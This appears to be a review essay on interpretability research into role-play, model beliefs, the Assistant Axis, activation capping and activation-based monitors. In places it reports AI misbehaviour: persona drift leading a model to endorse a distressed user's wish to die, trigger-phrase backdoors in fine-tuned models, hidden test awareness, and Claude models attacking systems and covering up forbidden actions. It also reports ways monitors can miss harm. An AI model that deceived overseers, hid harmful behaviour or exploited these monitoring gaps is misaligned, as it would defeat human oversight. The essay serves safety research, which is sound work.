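In a loose sense, a model believes whatever it asserts in its current role. By this standard, Gemma came to believe in chakras, and Llama believed in the aether when it played Darwin. A stricter standard also requires an internal state that marks the claim as true. Gemma may have met this standard after the chakras conversation, if the probe was measuring truth, but Llama mostly didn't when it was given only a prompt. The strictest standard requires the model to reason from the claim, maintain it when challenged and still hold it after the role ends.

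Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of truth scores and the two behavioural tests, without claiming that the model literally has beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the term "role-play", partly because one critical exchange undid much of the change. Neither study tested whether the model still treats a claim as true after the role explicitly ends.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini elaborate role-play scenarios, such as one in which a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents hides a security breach from the president. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always stopped playing the character and identified itself correctly.

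But when the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and neither did assigning it an implausible character. Smith and colleagues suggest that a plausible prompt can change what the model represents as true about itself, while an obvious pretence doesn't. This explanation fits the weak effect of stories in Gemma 3, but it fits the historical characters less well. A model has plenty of evidence that it isn't Darwin, yet Llama always gave the assigned name when a system prompt assigned it one of these characters.

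If a model represents a claim as false but asserts it while playing a role, it is either lying or performing, depending on whether the user knows about the role. If the prompt has changed the model's assessment of the claim, the same assertion is an honest mistake. A truth probe can help distinguish a mistake from the other two cases only if it still measures the same thing when the model is playing the role.

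### An experiment that would decide

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to use both approaches on the same model and the same claims. They could write matched pairs of answers about the aether and other outdated ideas, and test each pair after five kinds of text of equal length:

| Text before the question | Who speaks | Does it argue for the aether? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated facts | Ordinary assistant | No |
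| Darwin's life | Darwin | No |
| A case for the aether | Darwin | Yes |
| The same case | Ordinary assistant | Yes |
| The same case, quoted in a story | A fictional physicist | Yes |

Comparing the second and third rows would show how much the argument adds to the effect of the character. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether the character adds anything to the effect of the argument, and the last row would test whether the model has to make the argument itself. Each answer should appear once in the user's message and once in the model's reply, and the researchers should report absolute scores as well as margins.

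They would also need to train two probes, one on plain facts, as in the study of historical characters, and one on many contexts, including opposite day and characters who sincerely defend false beliefs. The labels for the second probe would always follow the real facts. They would then test both probes on characters and subjects absent from the training data, so that the second couldn't succeed by memorizing which statements are false.

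If Darwin's case for the aether reverses the first probe but not the second, the model would still have a usable record of the truth, and the first probe would have been reading something closer to the character's view. If both probes reverse on the aether but still work on general facts, there would be much stronger evidence that what the model represents as true has really changed. Even then, the model might still represent the truth in a form that neither probe can read, so the researchers should also tell it to stop role-playing and repeat the challenge and reasoning tests.

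Given the present evidence, the argument for the aether would most likely have a much larger effect than Darwin's biography, and most of the effect would likely disappear when the role ends. It is harder to predict whether the second probe would hold steady. Ying and colleagues found that one probe can cover several kinds of truth and lying, but their training data did not include characters who are sincerely wrong.

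## Whether internal changes predict harmful behaviour

Developers who want to prevent harm usually care more about what a model will do next than about what it represents as true. Truth probes are of limited help in predicting behaviour. Their readings can flip during a conversation, and in models fine-tuned to play a character, truth scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.21) with which claims the model later defended. Other researchers have looked for directions that track a model's character, and some have tested whether movement along these directions precedes harmful answers.

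### What a useful prediction has to do

An internal change can warn of harmful behaviour only if it can be measured before the behaviour occurs. Many studies average a model's internal states over the words of a reply and compare the result with a rating of the same reply. The words of a cruel reply affect those states, so a high correlation shows that the direction being measured responds to cruelty, but not that it could have predicted the cruel reply.

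An internal reading should also do better than a reader of the prompt. Nobody needs to look inside a model to guess that the system prompt "You are a demon" might cause trouble. A fair test would fit one predictor to the text and another to the text and the internal states together, then compare how much of the variation in harmful behaviour each one explains:

gain = R²(text + states) − R²(text)

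R² is the share of the variation that a predictor explains. Suppose a model's internal states explain 25% on their own, the text explains 50%, and the two together explain 52%. The states add only 2 percentage points to what the text already explains, although they look informative on their own.

A monitor built using one kind of conversation also has to work on other kinds. Some probes for evaluation awareness fail on other kinds because they learn the format of their training prompts.

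Changing the internal state should also change the behaviour. A state can predict behaviour without causing it, as a barometer can forecast a storm, but that correlation can disappear when developers retrain the model or users find new ways to phrase a request. Developers also can't change the behaviour by adjusting a state that doesn't cause it.

### An axis built from 275 characters

*The Assistant Axis*, a study of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, comes closest to testing all of this. The researchers first had each model play a large cast of characters:

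1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive.
2. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question was how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the replies that didn't play it.
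4. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies. A role could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play.
5. They subtracted the average of all these vectors from each one, and applied principal component analysis to the results.

The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers then asked the same questions without assigning a role. The resulting vector lay within 3% of the consultants' end of the range on the first component, but well inside the range on the other nine components they checked.

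This suggested that the main difference between roles is how much they resemble the default assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis to measure that directly:

axis = average state as the default assistant − average state in full role-play

The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. A model's position is its projection on the axis, so a high value means its state is close to the default assistant's.

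The axis leaves out most of the variation in a model's states. On ordinary chat replies, the components from the role experiment together accounted for only 19–34% of it. Much of the rest probably concerns the content and wording of the reply.

At least part of the axis exists before a model becomes an assistant. The researchers took the axis from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the matching base models. Steering toward the assistant end made the base models complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model already knows, as we would expect under the selection view.

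### Which conversations move the model

The researchers tested whether a model's position changes during a conversation by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic in coding, writing, emotional problems or the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of these four areas and gave the model under test no system prompt.

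The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the conversations about emotional problems and about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

Whether the model stayed near its assistant persona seemed to depend on the kind of message users sent. Technical questions, editing, practical instructions and tasks with a clear end kept it there. It moved away when users revealed emotional vulnerability, asked for writing in a particular voice, pressed it to reflect on its own processes or demanded to know what its existence feels like.

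The researchers also tested how well the user's messages alone predict the model's position. They took about 15,000 user messages for each model and used a separate model, with only 0.6 billion weights, to convert each message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. A regression on these embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position during its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

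The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. The two figures don't fully establish this. The messages came from all four areas, so an embedding that did little more than distinguish coding from emotional problems could predict position fairly well. Successive messages in a conversation also tend to be similar, as the researchers partly acknowledge, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the last message from that of the whole exchange.

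The first figure is a problem for using the axis as a monitor, because a small program without access to the model's states can recover more than half of what the axis measures. The remaining 23–47% might be information found only in the states, but some of it could be noise, and a stronger text-based predictor with access to the whole conversation might recover more. Activations seem most likely to help with tracking gradual movement within a conversation, which the latest message predicted badly.

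These figures describe the position of the activations, but a developer wants to predict harm. To show how much the activations add to the text, the researchers would have to predict harmful answers from the text alone, from the position alone, and from both together.

### From the first reply to the second

The model's position on the axis gave some warning of harmful answers. The researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each one with 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. They compared the model's position during its first reply with how often its second reply was harmful.

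The correlation between position and harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Position therefore explained about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the correlation).

Whether a model gives harmful answers depends partly on the role it plays. The angel and the demon were at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, not whether the new character is kind or cruel. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a position there is fairly good evidence that the next answer will be safe. A position far from that end is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to predict harm.

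Someone reading the prompts could easily tell the angel from the demon, so in this experiment the text might well predict harmful behaviour better than the axis does. The axis could be more useful when nobody assigns a role and the conversation gradually goes wrong. For such conversations, the researchers report individual cases rather than a correlation. In one, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen's position on the axis fell as the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen was encouraging the user's theories and calling the user a pioneer.

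The position can track a recovery as well as a decline, at least in one example. Qwen began in the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

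### Capping the axis

To test whether the internal changes cause harmful behaviour, the researchers steered the models on 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the questions alone. Steering toward the assistant lowered the rate considerably. The models usually still answered, but more safely. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the steered model recommended boycotts instead of vandalism.

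Steering the model away from the assistant persona slightly raised the rate of harmful answers and made the model less likely to identify as an AI. When the system prompt gave Qwen the role of an economist and the user asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

Constant steering also changes states that were already normal. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

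h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the state and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the state does not change.

Capping several adjacent layers at once worked best (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama). The threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections in the role experiment, which was close to the average for the default assistant. These settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% while largely preserving performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

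This is good evidence that the part of the state along the axis contributes to harmful answers. The reported drop may somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, so if the models started from the success rates above, the capped versions would still have given harmful answers to roughly 26–35% of the prompts.

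Capping can work well even though the axis is only a moderate predictor of harm, because capping moves both the angel and the demon back toward the assistant and so prevents harm without telling them apart. It may also restrict harmless characters. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, and none of the four performance tests measures creative writing.

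The researchers also replayed some of the conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user in distress had grown attached to Llama, which, without capping, eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the original user messages, although a real user would have reacted to the new replies. All the users were simulated, and the three models are much less capable than the best current ones.

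### Directions for single traits

A direction for one trait, such as malice, might separate the demon from the angel, which the Assistant Axis can't do. Researchers usually build such a direction in the same way as a steering vector, from replies that show the trait and replies that lack it. They have tested these directions on changes caused by prompts and by training.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tried to forecast a chatbot's traits from its system prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used prompts and steering to change how a model plays economic games. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to have a bad character. Mukherjee and colleagues also studied fine-tuning, but made their predictions from behaviour alone.

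| Study | What changed the model | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Prompts and conversations | States during the first reply | Harmful answers to the next question |
| Karny and colleagues | System prompts | The state at the end of the prompt, before any reply | The strength of the trait that the prompt was meant to express |
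| Sun and Zhang | Prompts and steering | States during a reply | Ratings of the same reply |
| Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning | States during a reply | Ratings of the same reply |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Bad replies on one subject | Bad replies on other subjects |

### Forecasting traits from a system prompt

Karny and colleagues made the earliest reading of all. They took the state a at the last token of the system prompt, before the user had typed anything, and projected it on the trait direction b:

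score = a · b / ‖b‖

The scores were checked using system prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, which another model wrote to express a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 57% for sycophancy and for encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

These numbers look better than those for the Assistant Axis, but they measure something different. The level describes what the prompt's writer intended, not what the chatbot went on to do. A person could probably estimate the level by reading the prompt. Shorter prompts also gave larger scores, even when the meaning was the same.

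The weak result for hallucination is a bad sign for safety uses, because the traits that developers most need to forecast are often ones that no prompt requests. A developer might ask a support chatbot to be formal, but would not ask it to invent facts.

Karny and colleagues then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support, and showed about half of them a chart of its predicted traits. The chart made no significant difference to the chatbots they designed or to their confidence that they could anticipate unintended behaviour. People who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot (5.6 on a 7-point scale, against 5.1 for the others), but their trust had not grown significantly more during the session than the other group's, so the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, such a chart could make people less careful by increasing their trust without improving their understanding.

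According to the study, participants also misjudged 11 of 15 traits. But the study assumes that the internal scores describe the chatbot accurately, so some of these apparent mistakes could be errors in the scores.

### When generous words and generous choices differ

Economic games are a cleaner test of behaviour because the model has to choose an amount of money. Sun and Zhang built a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B and tested it on six games. When a prompt encouraged altruism, the model's replies had larger projections on the direction, and another model rated them as more altruistic. Prompts that encouraged selfishness made little difference compared with no prompt, which may mean the model was selfish by default or that selfishness has a separate direction.

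Steering also changed the model's choices. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism. Steering away from altruism was less reliable. In two games, doing so at high strengths increased the model's offers instead of reducing them.

As steering along a direction for forgiveness grew stronger, the model's replies sounded more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them. In a version of the Trust Game where the other player had betrayed the model earlier, the steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30, less than it would have sent without steering.

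The direction came from written answers to moral dilemmas, so it probably captures the language of forgiveness better than the behaviour of a forgiving player. A monitor with the same fault could miss an agent that acts harmfully while using kind language, which matters more as models use tools and spend money. Such a gap between language and behaviour would be consistent with the finding that long conversations change a model's stated views and its actions by different amounts.

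### Directions in fine-tuned models

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer everyday questions, such as ones about health, in the voice of an evil assistant. After fine-tuning, prompts that appealed to the evil character got usable harmful instructions from Llama 76% of the time, up from 1%, and from Qwen 81% of the time, up from 0%.

In the fine-tuned Qwen models, projection on an "evil" direction rose and fell with ratings of how evil the replies were. Projections were high when misuse succeeded and stayed near the baseline when direct requests failed. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also averaged the states over the replies instead of measuring them before the model replied. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions contain different words, so their states would differ whatever caused the model to refuse or comply.

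In a further experiment, half of the training examples began with a trigger phrase and had evil answers, and the other half had no trigger and good answers. Without the trigger, the trained model behaved well and its projection on the evil direction stayed near the baseline. With the trigger, its evil behaviour and its projection both rose sharply.

This is encouraging for a monitor that runs while people use the model, but not for a check before release, because someone who measured the projection on ordinary test questions would have seen nothing unusual. The same limit applies to prompts, because the character in the Hitler experiment could stay hidden until a question included the right tags.

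### Predicting behaviour from other behaviour

Any internal monitor also has to compete with simply testing the model. The line that Mukherjee and colleagues reported in November 2026, which links a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour on one subject to its behaviour on others, needs no internal measurements. With p as the rate of unsafe or sycophantic replies, it is approximately

Φ⁻¹(p on another subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p on the trained subject)

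Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on medicine 50% of the time would give it on home repairs about 31% of the time. If the rate on medicine rose to 84%, the rate on home repairs would rise to about 54%.

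In the main experiments, the shared line for each pair of subjects had an R² of at least 0.9. The line predicted models left out of the fit less accurately, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the pattern. For example, when the training data covered extreme sports and the test covered medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

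The 0.67 and the 15–27% for the Assistant Axis can't be compared directly, because Mukherjee and colleagues predicted average rates across many fine-tuned models, while the Assistant Axis experiment predicted what one model would do after different opening exchanges. The 0.67 still sets a demanding standard for internal measures of the effects of training. It does not cover changes caused by prompts, for which the closest equivalent is the log-odds formula. That formula predicted how many examples it takes for a persona to become the more likely one, and its constants also came from observed answers.

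In the same study, the layer at which a direction most easily triggered a behaviour didn't predict how training at that layer would make the behaviour spread. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less than fine-tuning only the first three. For advice on medicine and home repairs, the slopes were 0.37 and 0.63. Steering caused the most unsafe replies at the middle layers, but its slope had no consistent relation to depth.

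### A thought that stays out of the output

An internal change can also leave the output unchanged. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To detect the word, he took the model's internal state when it was about to talk about that word and subtracted the average state for other words. He then measured how closely the model's state at each token of the sentence matched the resulting vector.

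In every model, the match was stronger for this word than for unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word was clearly present about two-thirds of the way through the network, but the match returned to baseline by the final layer, so the word had essentially no effect on the sentence the model was writing. In the older Claude 3 models, the match stayed above baseline through the final layer, which may mean the word was closer to appearing in the output.

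Telling a model not to think about the word weakened the match but usually left it above baseline. A monitor that looks for a dangerous concept in the middle layers could therefore raise an alarm when a user has only told the model to avoid the subject. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly telling the model to think about it. Merely mentioning the word in a sentence such as "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect, so the model was responding to more than the word's presence in the prompt.

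The experiment doesn't prove that such a state is harmless. The test covered only the words the model was writing at the time, but attention lets later tokens use the middle-layer activations of earlier ones, so the state could in principle affect a decision several sentences later.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a related gap between the knowledge a model contains and how it behaves. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. In these cases the model's harmless output is misleading, and looking inside the model reveals a risk that ordinary tests would miss.

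Asking the model about its own internal states is an unreliable alternative. When Lindsey inserted a concept into Opus 4.1's internal states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best choice of layer and strength. It did not report injected thoughts when there were none, so only its positive reports were informative.

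### Monitoring in practice

Developers nevertheless have growing reasons to monitor internal states. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the usual way of monitoring a model, reading its output and written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

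The trend can also make an internal monitor more valuable even if the monitor itself doesn't improve, because activations add more when the text reveals less. The studies of prompts and personas mostly used small or medium-sized open models without written reasoning, so they may underestimate what activations could add in the newest systems.

Shone and Dunlap used single neurons in open models to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because they need no labels, they could help when nobody has yet collected examples of a new kind of harm.

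A newer kind of tool translates a state into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards both copies more when the rebuilt state is closer to the original. A person reading the description may notice something that nobody thought to build a probe for.

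Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than accurate descriptions, so its descriptions can be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

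Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents after they happen. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what in the context led to those decisions. This is easier than prediction because investigators already know which behaviour to explain and have time to check their answer.
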